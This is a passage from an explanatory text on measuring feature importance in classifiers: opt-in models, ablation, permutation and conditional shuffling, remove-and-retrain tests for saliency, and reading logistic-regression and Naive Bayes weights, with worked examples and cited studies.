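The same model scored much lower without training, reaching only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone. Chandak and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on how well the choices separate right answers from wrong ones, since a better classifier might separate them better. They also note that a model given both the question and the choices need not use these shortcuts. An opt-in score therefore measures what is available in the data, not what a model given the full input relies on.

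Sometimes a model can infer the missing question from the choices. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an item whose choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three don't degrade, and answer that question. The first route reveals a flaw in the item, while the second requires some of the knowledge being tested, but the opt-in score is the same for both. For this reason, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that accuracy from the choices alone is not enough to call a dataset or a model flawed. *BenchMarker* also has models guess the missing question, and flags an item only if they answer correctly but guess a different question.

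An opt-in model may also start with knowledge that its training data lacks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained language models on the text of visual tests, without the images. On VSI-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates, training raised a model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, which requires expert knowledge, the model gained little. But GPT-4o, a different model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. A small gain from training on one group of inputs is therefore weak evidence that the group contains little information.

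### Features that matter only in combination

A feature that is useful only alongside another also scores zero in an opt-in model. In the earlier example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, where the label is Y = ZW plus noise and Q is a proxy for Z, all three features score zero alone. Suppose Z and W are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. If Z is 2, the label is 2W plus noise, and W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the best guess for the label is still zero. The same reasoning applies to W and Q.

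Removing a feature gives different results. Without W, the best guess is zero and the model loses all the variance it had explained, which is 1. Without Z, the model can use Q instead and loses 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Q and Z. The table again uses ρ = 0.9.

| Feature | Alone | Added to a model with W | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| W | 0 | | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

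A base model that contains W shows the value of both Z and Q, but the single-feature scores give an analyst no reason to choose W as the base. Forward selection, a common procedure that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain, would therefore have no useful first step.

The zeros in the first column depend partly on the loss. When Z is large, the best guess stays the same but the label will probably lie further from zero, and knowing this doesn't reduce squared error. Ewald and colleagues show that, for the best possible model, a feature that scores zero under log loss must be statistically independent of the label, while one that scores zero under squared error may still be dependent on it. But if the label recorded only whether ZW was positive, all three features would score zero even under log loss.

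The same failure affects checks on language data. Each example in the SNLI dataset pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a classifier decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Researchers had trained models on the hypothesis alone and treated the examples those models got wrong as "hard", meaning free of simple giveaways. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model some trivial patterns from the premise, and it solved 15% of the hard examples. They also built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no model can detect from one part of the input.

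A feature can score zero alone even without an interaction. König and colleagues describe an exam in which doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of attenders have done the homework, compared with three-quarters of the others. Attenders average 4 × 0.25 + 2 = 3 points and the others average 4 × 0.75 = 3. Attendance therefore predicts nothing by itself, although it adds two points for every student who attends. When attendance is added to a model that already includes homework, it explains a quarter of the variance in the results. Suppressors, which help a model by cancelling noise in another feature, also tend to score zero alone.

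### Reading opt-in and ablation results together

König and colleagues connect the two scores with an exact formula:

ablation drop of feature j = v({j}) + cooperative impact

The cooperative impact of feature j is the difference discussed earlier, the joint value minus the two separate values, with all the other features treated as one group. Both scores must use the same loss. The comparison is easier to interpret with squared error or log loss than with accuracy. With accuracy, even feature 3 in the three-feature example has a negative cooperative impact.

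König and colleagues applied this to data on about 6,500 wines, predicting a quality score from ten chemical measurements. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors on its own, but its ablation drop was close to zero because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar predicted little on its own but had one of the largest drops. Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines tended to score lower, which offset a positive relationship between sugar and quality. The correlation between sugar and quality was −0.03 across all the wines, but averaged 0.17 among wines of similar density.

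| Alone | On removal | Possible explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Other features carry the same information; the feature is a proxy; the classifier counts overlapping evidence twice | Citric acidity |
| Low | High | The feature interacts with another; a correlated feature masks its effect; it is a suppressor | Residual sugar; W in the product example |
| High | High | The feature carries information that the others lack, possibly as a proxy for something unmeasured; overlap and interaction may both be present and offset each other | Linear extrapolation |
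| Low | Low | The feature is irrelevant; it needs a partner but another feature can replace it; the model or the data are too weak to reveal its value | Q in the product example |

The last row is the most dangerous, because an analyst who sees two low scores will usually delete the feature. In the product example, deleting Q does no harm as long as Z remains available. But if Q is cheap to measure and Z is expensive, the analyst loses a substitute that could retain 81% of the explained variance.

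As a fuller check, *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proposes measuring a feature's gain over every possible base set and recording the smallest and largest gains along with the gain alone. The drop from the gain alone to the smallest gain measures redundancy, and the rise to the largest measures synergy, the extra value a feature has in combination with others. For Q, the gain alone and the smallest gain are both zero, but the largest is 0.81, when W is in the base and Z is not. With twenty features, there are 524,288 base sets for each feature. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) also separates redundancy from synergy, and identifies which other features produce each. It recommends repeating the analysis with several kinds of model, because the results depend on which relationships a model can represent.

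## Scrambling a feature without retraining

Ablation studies and opt-in models both involve training new classifiers, which is little help to someone who needs to understand one particular model. A bank's auditor wants to know how much the bank's credit model depends on income, and the auditor can't learn that from a second model trained without income. An engineer may want to know how badly a working classifier would perform if one of its sensors began sending meaningless readings before anyone had time to retrain it. Both can test the existing model by scrambling one of its inputs.

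### Permutation importance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the standard method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training examples, so the examples left out of its sample can serve as its test set. Breiman's procedure, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) set it out in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, has four steps:

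1. Measure a tree's accuracy on the examples it did not learn from.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among those examples, leaving the labels and all other features in place.
3. Measure the tree's accuracy again.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first, and average the result over all the trees.

The same idea works for any model f and any loss L. With n test examples,

permutation importance of feature j = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

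where yᵢ is the label of example i, xᵢ is its list of features, and xᵢ′ is the same list with the value of feature j taken from a randomly chosen other row. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. For twenty features and ten shuffles, the model has to make 201 rounds of predictions, but nobody has to train anything.

A feature that the model ignores scores exactly zero, because shuffling it can't change any prediction. With ablation, its score may not be zero, because the retrained model may use features differently. Shuffling keeps the feature's average and spread but breaks its links to both the label and the other features. Breaking the links to the other features causes most of the problems with this method.

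### Constants and deleted words

Instead of shuffling a feature, an analyst can replace all its values with a constant, usually zero or the feature's average. This removes the randomness, but the result then depends on the constant, which may be a value no real item has. For example, no living patient has a blood pressure of zero, and if a yes-or-no feature is coded as 0 and 1, no item has an average value such as 0.3.

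Most text classifiers accept texts of any length, so an analyst can delete one word from an email, run the classifier again and record how far the predicted probability of spam falls. If the classifier computes a linear score from word counts, deleting one occurrence of a word lowers the score by that word's weight.

In a language model, the effect of deleting a word depends on the rest of the text. Deleting "not" from "the battery is not good" reverses the sentence's meaning, so the change in the prediction can't be attributed to "not" alone. Deleting "refund" from an email that also contains "money back" may hardly change the prediction, because either phrase is enough for a confident prediction. Deletion can also leave broken sentences unlike those in the classifier's training data.

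### Why shuffling costs more than retraining

In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 are near-duplicates and feature 3 is independent of both within each class. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls from the full classifier's 74.2%. The results for feature 2 are the same as for feature 1.

| Feature | Retrained without it | Replaced by its average | Replaced by zero | Shuffled |
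|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

The 4.4-point loss from scrambling feature 1 has three sources. The classifier loses 0.3 points because feature 1 carries a little information that the others lack. It loses another 1.0 because the weight of feature 2 stays at 0.53 instead of rising to 1.00 as it does after retraining. It loses the remaining 3.1 because it still multiplies the shuffled values by 0.53 and adds them to the score, and this noise pushes some items across the threshold.

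Feature 3 has no near-duplicate, so the best weights for features 1 and 2 are the same with or without it. Replacing it with its average therefore causes exactly the same drop as retraining without it. The rest of the 9.0-point drop is noise. Replacing the feature with zero causes a larger drop than replacing it with its average, because zero is the typical value in class A and so moves every item's score towards that class.

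The engineer with the faulty sensor needs the 4.4-point figure, at least if the fault produces random but realistic readings, while someone deciding whether to buy the sensor needs the 0.3-point figure.

### Shuffling and the squared weight

For linear models there is an exact result, which Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* and which some earlier papers also contain. If least squares fitted the model and the loss is squared error, then on the training data

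average permutation importance of feature j = 2 × wⱼ² × variance of feature j

where wⱼ is the feature's weight and the average runs over all possible shuffles. When a shuffle replaces the value x with x′, the prediction changes by wⱼ(x′ − x). The errors of a least-squares model are uncorrelated with its features, so the mean squared error rises by the average of wⱼ²(x′ − x)². The squared difference between two random draws of a feature averages twice its variance, which gives the formula.

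The formula doesn't include correlations between features. A feature with variance 1 and weight 2 has a permutation importance of 8 whether it is independent of the other features or has a correlation of 0.9 with one of them. Its ablation drop, as calculated earlier, is 4 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. The formula also roughly predicts the results of the three-feature example, although that example measures accuracy instead of squared error. Squared weight times variance is 2.1 times as large for feature 3 as for feature 1, and shuffling feature 3 lowers accuracy by about twice as much.

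### Impossible inputs

The theorem covers only linear models, so Hooker and Mentch used a simulation to study flexible ones. They generated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a numerical label that was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, feature 6 had a weight of 0, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on sets of 2,000 examples and ranked the features by permutation importance.

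When all the features were independent, the three kinds of model gave the same ranking. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models' ranking did not change. But the forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight as 1 and 2, and often above feature 9, which has a larger weight.

Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation. If two features rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no examples in which one is high and the other low, but shuffling produces many of them. They give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 2 differ by more than 1 in about 2.5% of real items and 53% of shuffled ones. The linear score is calculated the same way for these items as for the rest, but a flexible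 model's predictions for them depend on whatever the training algorithm happened to do where it had no data.

A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The label was feature 1 plus noise, and feature 2 had no effect on it but had a correlation of 0.9 with feature 1. The forest's predictions correctly depended only on feature 1 where there were data, but depended on both features in the empty corners. A tree predicts the average label of the training examples in a leaf, and a leaf that extends into an empty corner contains examples from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature the tree split on. Shuffling feature 2 moved many items into those corners and changed their predictions, which made feature 2 appear to matter. For neural networks, the main problem was that networks trained on similar data disagreed widely in the empty regions.

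Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature simulation for *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and got a different result for neural networks. Their forest again overrated the correlated pair, but their network, like the linear model, did not. The network explained 99% of the variance in new data, about as much as the linear model, while the forest explained 85%. A network that has learned the true formula closely enough can still follow it in regions without data.

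Extrapolation can affect linear models more than forests. Borgonovo and colleagues also predicted house prices in Boston from 13 features, and there the forest was least affected. The most affected model was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, although it predicted the test data best. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was only 84, so the model with the shuffled column did far worse than always guessing the mean price. A product of two features can become enormous when shuffling combines values that never occur together.

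Shuffling correlated features as a block avoids some of these inputs without extra computation. In the three-feature example, the analyst moves each pair of values for features 1 and 2 together to another row, so the two still match. The classifier's score then drops by 15.3 points, compared with 9.0 for feature 3, which shows the heavy reliance on the pair that the separate shuffles understate. As with group ablation, the analyst has to know which features belong together.

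### Shuffling among similar items

Strobl and colleagues point out that ordinary shuffling tests whether a feature is independent of the label and of the other features at once, so a high score may reflect only a correlation between features, which doesn't matter to someone studying the label. They instead propose conditional permutation, which swaps a feature's values only between items with similar values for the other features. To test a patient's weight, for example, the analyst would swap weights among patients of similar height.

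In a random forest, the groups come from the trees' splits. To shuffle feature j in one tree, the method takes the values at which that tree splits the features correlated with j, uses them to divide the data into a grid, and shuffles j only within each cell. The rest follows Breiman's procedure.

Strobl and colleagues tested this on twelve features, of which the first four correlated with one another at 0.9. Features 1 and 2 had weights of 5, and features 5 and 6, which were independent, had weights of −5. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features. Conditional shuffling gave features 1, 2, 5 and 6 nearly equal scores. It still overrated correlated features with small or zero weights, but much less than ordinary shuffling did.

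The nearly equal scores suggest that the grid removes only part of the dependence. In this simulation, the correlated features predict about 87% of one another's variance. Perfect conditional shuffling could therefore move features 1 and 2 only slightly, and they should score about an eighth as much as features 5 and 6. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, let the user set the degree of conditioning with a threshold, which moves the measure closer to ordinary shuffling or further from it. Another simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found that when each split could choose among more features, the conditional scores were higher for uncorrelated features than for equally influential correlated ones.

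Which of these results counts as an error depends on what the analyst wants to measure. The letter *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* calls it "not outright wrong" for a feature with no effect of its own to score highly through correlation. But someone used to reading regression weights would not expect such a score.

### What conditional shuffling measures

When conditional shuffling works perfectly, it measures nearly the same thing as retraining. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model with linear dependence between the features, the conditional importance is about twice the ablation drop. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) explains the factor of two. It defines a feature's conditional importance for a single prediction as the average squared change in the model's output when the feature is replaced with values that are plausible given the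 item's other features. This average equals the variance of the outputs across the plausible values plus the squared distance between the original output and their mean.

The second part is the single-item version of the ablation drop, because the best model without the feature would predict that mean. The two parts are equal on average over the whole population, so the total is twice the drop, but they can differ a lot for one item. If the plausible values produce outputs of 0 or 10 with equal probability and the item's own output is 10, both parts are 25. If the plausible outputs instead range evenly from 0 to 10 and the item's output is 5, the second part is zero but the first is positive. Scrambling and ablation can therefore rank features differently for a single item, even when their totals over the data differ only by a factor of two.

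In the three-feature example, perfect conditional shuffling lowers performance by 0.7 points for feature 1 and 8.1 for feature 3. Feature 1 looks almost worthless, as it did in the ablation study, because its near-duplicate determines most of its value and leaves little to shuffle. Conditional shuffling removes the impossible inputs, but it no longer measures how heavily the fixed model relies on the feature.

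In the ten-feature simulation, Hooker and Mentch judge the scores against the weights, so features 1 and 2 should tie with features 3, 4 and 5. Borgonovo and colleagues instead judge them against conditional importance, which falls from 0.167 to 0.033 for features 1 and 2 when the correlation between them rises to 0.9. By that standard, features 1 and 2 should rank below feature 7, even though it has half their weight.

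Conditional shuffling also requires a model of how each feature depends on the others, and building it takes most of the effort. Borgonovo and colleagues first use each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal distribution. They then predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions, and convert the result to the original scale. A second version replaces the shuffled errors with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that imitate their correlations. Both versions have a guarantee if the converted features follow a joint normal distribution.

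On the Boston data, the first version cut the score for zoned land from about 220 to 0.72, but the knockoffs cut it only to 54. The two methods have the same guarantee, yet their scores differed by a factor of 75, so analysts should check the replacement values before they trust the scores. *xplainfi* offers several other ways to generate replacement values. The simplest assumes normal distributions and handles only continuous features, while the more flexible ones take longer to run.

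The title of the 2021 journal version, by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, includes the phrase "there is no free variable importance", meaning that an analyst has to fit at least one more model, either of the label without the feature or of the feature given the others. One option is to shuffle a feature, retrain on the shuffled data and measure the loss. Both models then have the same number of features, which makes comparing them fairer. On hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important when they shuffled it without retraining the forest and unimportant when they retrained, probably because the data also contain a "feels-like" temperature.

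### Small steps and decorrelated LOCO

In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) propose a score that ignores correlation between features, as ordinary shuffling does in a linear model, but avoids impossible inputs. They consider understating a correlated feature's importance as harmful as extrapolating, especially if someone may later break the correlation by controlling the two features separately.

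Their method divides the range of a feature into short intervals. It moves each item's value from one end of its interval to the other, holding the item's other features fixed, and records the change in the prediction. It then joins the changes from neighbouring intervals into curves across the whole range, and the variance of these curves is the feature's importance. Since no item moves far, the model rarely has to predict for unlikely combinations of feature values. In a linear model with features of variance 1, the importance equals the feature's squared weight, however correlated the features are, whereas a conditional measure shrinks towards zero as the correlation approaches 1.

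The method works poorly on models whose predictions jump up and down over short distances, such as forests, because the sum of many small jumps can look like an interaction that isn't there. Zhu and Apley reduce this problem by joining steps from items with similar values of the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two simpler scores based on the same idea. One gave values far from their target and depended on the number of intervals. The other scored the correlated pair as if the two features were independent, which misses the conditional target but is what Zhu and Apley would want.

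Verdinelli and Wasserman approach the problem from the side of ablation. Their decorrelated LOCO is the measure mentioned earlier, the drop that retraining would cause if the feature were independent of all the others. Let W be the feature of interest, Z the remaining features, and μ(w, z) the best prediction from both. Then

decorrelated LOCO = average of (μ(w, z) − μ₀(z))² ÷ variance of W

where w and z come from separately chosen items and μ₀(z) is the average of μ(w, z) over all values of w. In a linear model this is the squared weight.

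Ordinary shuffling also pairs one item's w with another item's z. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a perfect model, permutation importance is twice the value of decorrelated LOCO before that value is divided by the variance. Decorrelated LOCO therefore suffers from extrapolation too. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the label was 5W plus noise and another feature was close to 3W², so most combinations of the two features never occurred, and the estimates were far too low. Ordinary model errors also distort decorrelated LOCO more than LOCO, because they affect the estimate in direct proportion instead of through their squares. A correction exists, but it requires estimating the density of the data and works worst when the correlation is strong.

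If the feature is an exact copy of another, its ordinary LOCO is zero, and any valid confidence interval for its decorrelated LOCO is infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer the infinitely wide interval in principle, because no one can separate the effects of two features using data in which the features never differ. For practical use, they still recommend the rescaled ablation drop.

### Remove-and-retrain tests for images

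Researchers met the same problem when they began to test saliency methods on image classifiers. These methods rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's output. Researchers blanked out the top-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. A sharp fall could mean that the ranking was right, or that the network failed because it had not been trained on images with so many blanks.

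Sara Hooker (not Giles Hooker, of the permutation paper), Erhan and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a standard ResNet-50 network on the ImageNet collection of photographs, where it reached 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, and the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images.

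Their remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, therefore blanks the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images and trains new networks from scratch. The best ranking is the one that makes accuracy fall fastest. They applied the test to 18 saliency methods on three image collections, training five networks for each condition. The basic methods did no better than a random ranking. The only methods that clearly beat it were some of those that combine many noisy rankings of the same image.

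Like ablation, the test can understate a pixel's importance when other pixels carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues try to detect such redundancy by removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy. They also acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model from the one whose pixel rankings they are testing.

Later work found other faults. Replacing pixels with a fixed colour marks which ones are missing, so a retrained network may learn from the outline of the blanks. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes several criticisms of fixed replacement values. Such criticisms led to a 2022 variant called ROAD, among other things. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that the scores depend partly on the structure of the images, however good the network or the ranking is. It advises against ranking saliency methods by these scores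 alone, but doesn't reject the test.

### An auction classifier with two sets of results

Kang (2026) used retraining and shuffling on one small neural network in *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and finding the most valuable set of compatible bids can take a long time. A quick method accepts the highest bids first. It fails when one large bid blocks several smaller ones that are worth more together. Kang's network predicts how much value the quick method will lose, so a slower program can take over the hard cases. It uses 20 features in six groups and separates hard auctions from easy ones with 94.7% accuracy.

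For the ablation study, Kang set each group of features to zero in turn and retrained from scratch with three random seeds. The full network's average error was 0.0336, on a scale where 1 means that the quick method loses all the value. Removing the statistics on bid values, such as their average and spread, lowered the error to 0.0325. The largest increase from removing any of the six groups was 0.0002, so on these results alone, none of them matters.

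Kang then shuffled one feature at a time in the trained network. Shuffling the average bid value raised the mean squared error by 0.013, about as much as adding a random error of 0.11 to each prediction would. The next largest increases came from shuffling the spread of bid values (0.009) and the spread of the ratio of a bid's value to the capacity it needs (0.008).

Kang attributes the ablation results to redundancy between groups, and the list of features makes that plausible. The value-to-capacity ratios belong to a different group from the bid values, so a network retrained without the bid values can still learn about them from the ratios. Removing both groups together would test this, but Kang removed only one group at a time. The shuffling scores may also be too high, because the average and the spread of bid values probably correlate, and shuffling would then have made the network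 predict from unlikely combinations of the two.

The two sets of results are still compatible. To save effort, an auction house could stop computing any one of the six groups if it retrained the network. But if it kept the current network and the bid values arrived in the wrong currency, the predictions would be much worse.

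## What the weight of a feature says

An analyst can read the weights of a linear classifier without retraining it, shuffling features or using any data. The weights are exact, and together with the intercept, a constant that the model adds to every score, they fully determine how the classifier decides. Anyone who has them can reproduce every decision and calculate how far a feature would have to change to reverse one. If a weight is zero, the classifier ignores that feature. Ablation drops and shuffling scores are estimates with sampling error, and they don't contain enough information to rebuild the classifier.

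Sources disagree about what else the weights show. A weight's exact meaning is narrower than the one given in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), which teaches that a weight "represents how important that input feature is to the classification decision".

### Log-odds, odds and probabilities

Logistic regression treats the score as the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of a class divided by the probability of the other class. UCLA's *How do I interpret odds ratios in logistic regression?* starts from a probability of 0.8, which gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. With P as the probability of the class in question, the model is

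ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

If feature j rises by one unit and every other feature in the model stays the same, the log-odds rise by wⱼ. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so the odds grow by a factor of exp(wⱼ), the odds ratio. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a 0.7 weight, which roughly doubles the odds.

The change in probability depends on the item's starting probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model that predicts a bad outcome, such as a loan default. One feature has a weight of 1.61, so each extra unit multiplies the odds by 5. Alice starts with a risk of 10% and Bob with 25%. The last row adds someone whose risk is already 99%.

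| Starting risk | Starting odds | Odds after one more unit | New risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Alice) | 0.11 | 0.56 | 35.7% | +25.7 points |
| 25% (Bob) | 0.33 | 1.67 | 62.5% | +37.5 points |
| 99% | 99 | 495 | 99.8% | +0.8 points |

If the lender treats anyone at 50% or above as high-risk, the extra unit moves Bob into that group but not Alice. It multiplies Alice's risk by about 3.6 and Bob's by 2.5, so an odds ratio of 5 does not mean "five times as likely".

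An analyst can summarize a feature's effect on the predicted probability as a single number by averaging it over the items. *Understanding the Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, does this for a logistic model that predicts whether a film gets a good review. The method raises and lowers each review's word count slightly, records the slope of the predicted probability, and averages the slopes. On average, one standard deviation more words lowers the probability of a good review by about 0.1. This figure depends on the collection of reviews. If the model were nearly certain about most of them, the same weight would give a much smaller figure.

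A feature may also never change while every other feature stays the same. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from the software library scikit-learn, predicts wages from a 1985 survey of 534 US workers. In every row of data that it prints, years of experience equal age minus years of education minus six. The weight of experience is the effect of one more year of experience at the same age and education, but by that formula no worker could gain a year of experience without a change in age or education. And because only the features in the model are held the same, a feature's weight usually changes when someone adds another feature correlated with it.

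### Units and reference categories

Suppose the school from the basketball example fits a logistic regression, and height in metres has a weight of 10. If the school records height in centimetres instead, the weight becomes 0.10. The odds ratio falls from about 22,000 per metre to 1.11 per centimetre, and every pupil's predicted probability stays the same.

To make weights comparable, analysts often standardise the features by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Each weight then refers to a change of one standard deviation. If the pupils' heights have a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, a weight of 0.10 per centimetre becomes 0.80. If the standard deviation were 4 centimetres, the same weight would become 0.40. So standardising removes the arbitrary unit but makes the weight depend on which people are in the data.

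The wage tutorial shows how much scaling can matter. Its model is a linear regression rather than a classifier, but scaling affects its weights in the same way.

| Feature | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member (yes or no) | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Years of education | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Years of experience | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.43 |
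| Age in years | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.36 |

Union membership has the largest raw weight in the model, but after scaling, its weight is the smallest of these four. The tutorial gives the wrong units for the education weight, describing it as 0.055 dollars an hour for each extra year. The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the weight means that each extra year of education raises the predicted wage by about 13%.

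Features that record a category cause a different problem. The usual method is to choose one category as the reference and give each of the others a yes-or-no column. *Logistic Regression* predicts whether a penguin is female from its measurements and its body-mass group. With the lightest group as the reference, the middle group has a weight of 0.65 and the heaviest a weight of −0.84. Make the middle group the reference, and the heaviest group's weight becomes −0.84 − 0.65 = −1.49. The intercept rises by 0.65 to compensate, and the predictions don't change. Each of these weights is a comparison between two groups, so "the weight of being heavy" has no value until someone names the other group. (In this case the data hardly support either comparison, since the standard errors of the two original weights are 1.25 and 1.66.)

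### Regularisation

Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, changes both the weights and the predicted probabilities. For example, a logistic regression might have one feature, which is +1 for half the items and −1 for the rest, and whose sign matches the class for 80% of the items in each half. Without a penalty, the weight is 1.39, and the model gives the matching class its correct probability of 80%. Adding a ridge penalty of 0.05 × w² to the average log loss lowers the weight to 0.90 and the probability to 71%. The classifier still makes the same decisions, because the sign of the score doesn't change.

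If the feature's sign matches the class every time, a larger weight always lowers the log loss, so without a penalty the weight would grow forever, as *Logistic Regression* explains. A penalty stops this growth, but the strength of the penalty then determines the size of the weight. The weight is 1.6 with the penalty above and 3.4 with a penalty a tenth as strong, although the feature predicts the class perfectly in both cases.

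Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, can also set some of them to exactly zero. In the wage data it dropped either age or experience. A zero weight reliably shows that the fitted rule doesn't use a feature, but scikit-learn warns that the feature may still be related to the label, since lasso removes features that add little to the others.

With a penalty, the choice of units also affects the predictions. Height in metres needs a weight 100 times as large as height in centimetres to have the same effect, and ridge squares the weight, so the penalty is 10,000 times as large. This is a good reason to standardise before regularising. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, similarly warn neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of which brain areas carry information. The weights depend on both the data and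 the penalty, and a measurement with no information about the label can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another measurement.

### Weights and contributions to one decision

A feature has the same weight for every item, but its effect on one decision also depends on the feature's value for that item. Jurafsky and Martin describe a small classifier that decides whether a film review is positive, and apply it to a review of 66 words and punctuation marks.

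| Feature | Weight | Value in this review | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Number of negative words | −5.0 | 2 | −10.0 |
| Contains "no" | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithm of the length | 0.7 | 4.19 | 2.9 |

With an intercept of 0.1, the score is 0.83, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is positive. The exclamation mark has the third-largest weight, ignoring sign, but adds nothing to this review's score. Length has the second-smallest weight but the third-largest product of weight and feature value.

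But the 2.9 points for length are misleading too. Every review has a length, so nearly all of them get two or three points from it, and those points hardly help to separate one review from another. A better measure compares the item with the average:

contribution of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the item's score and the average score. Suppose the logarithm of the length averages 4.6, which corresponds to about 100 words. Length then contributes 0.7 × (4.19 − 4.6) = −0.29, so this review's shortness lowers its score slightly. If 30% of reviews contain an exclamation mark, the lack of one contributes 2.0 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6.

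The distinction matters most for rare features. Suppose a spam filter gives a weight of 4 to the word "inheritance", which appears in one email in 1,000. An email that contains the word gets a contribution of almost 4, which multiplies its odds of being spam by about 55. The other 999 emails each get a contribution of −0.004. If the filter ignored the word, at most one decision in 1,000 could change, so its accuracy could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

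The standardised weight of "inheritance" is its weight times its standard deviation, or 4 × 0.032 = 0.13. A feature with a standardised weight of 0.5 moves the typical score about four times as much. In a linear model, the size of a feature's standardised weight equals the standard deviation of its contributions across all items. In a least-squares model, ranking features by this size gives the same order as shuffling. Someone maintaining the filter might reasonably use that ranking, but a person whose genuine email about an inheritance went to spam needs to know how much the word contributed to that email's score.

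But standardising doesn't make all features comparable. *Understanding the Features* points out that some features move by one standard deviation far more easily than others, and that a yes-or-no feature can only be on or off. For example, an email either contains the word "inheritance" or doesn't, so that feature can't change by its standard deviation of 0.032.

### Naive Bayes weights

A logistic regression sets all its weights together, to make the combined score fit the labels. Naive Bayes, the classifier from the study of competing synonyms, instead works out each feature's parameters from how that feature behaves within each class. For text with two classes this also gives a linear score, in which

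weight of a word = ln(share of the word in positive texts ÷ share of the word in negative texts)

*Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through an example with three negative and two positive reviews. The negative reviews contain 14 words, the positive ones contain 9, and there are 20 different words across both. The method adds one to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. "Fun" appears once in the positive reviews and never in the negative ones, so its share is 2/29 for positive reviews and 1/34 for negative ones, and its weight is 0.85. "Predictable" and "no" each have a weight of −0.53. To score the new review "predictable with no fun", the classifier skips "with" because it doesn't appear in the training reviews. It adds the other three weights, then subtracts 0.41 because negative reviews are more common. The total is about −0.62, or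 a 35% probability that the review is positive.

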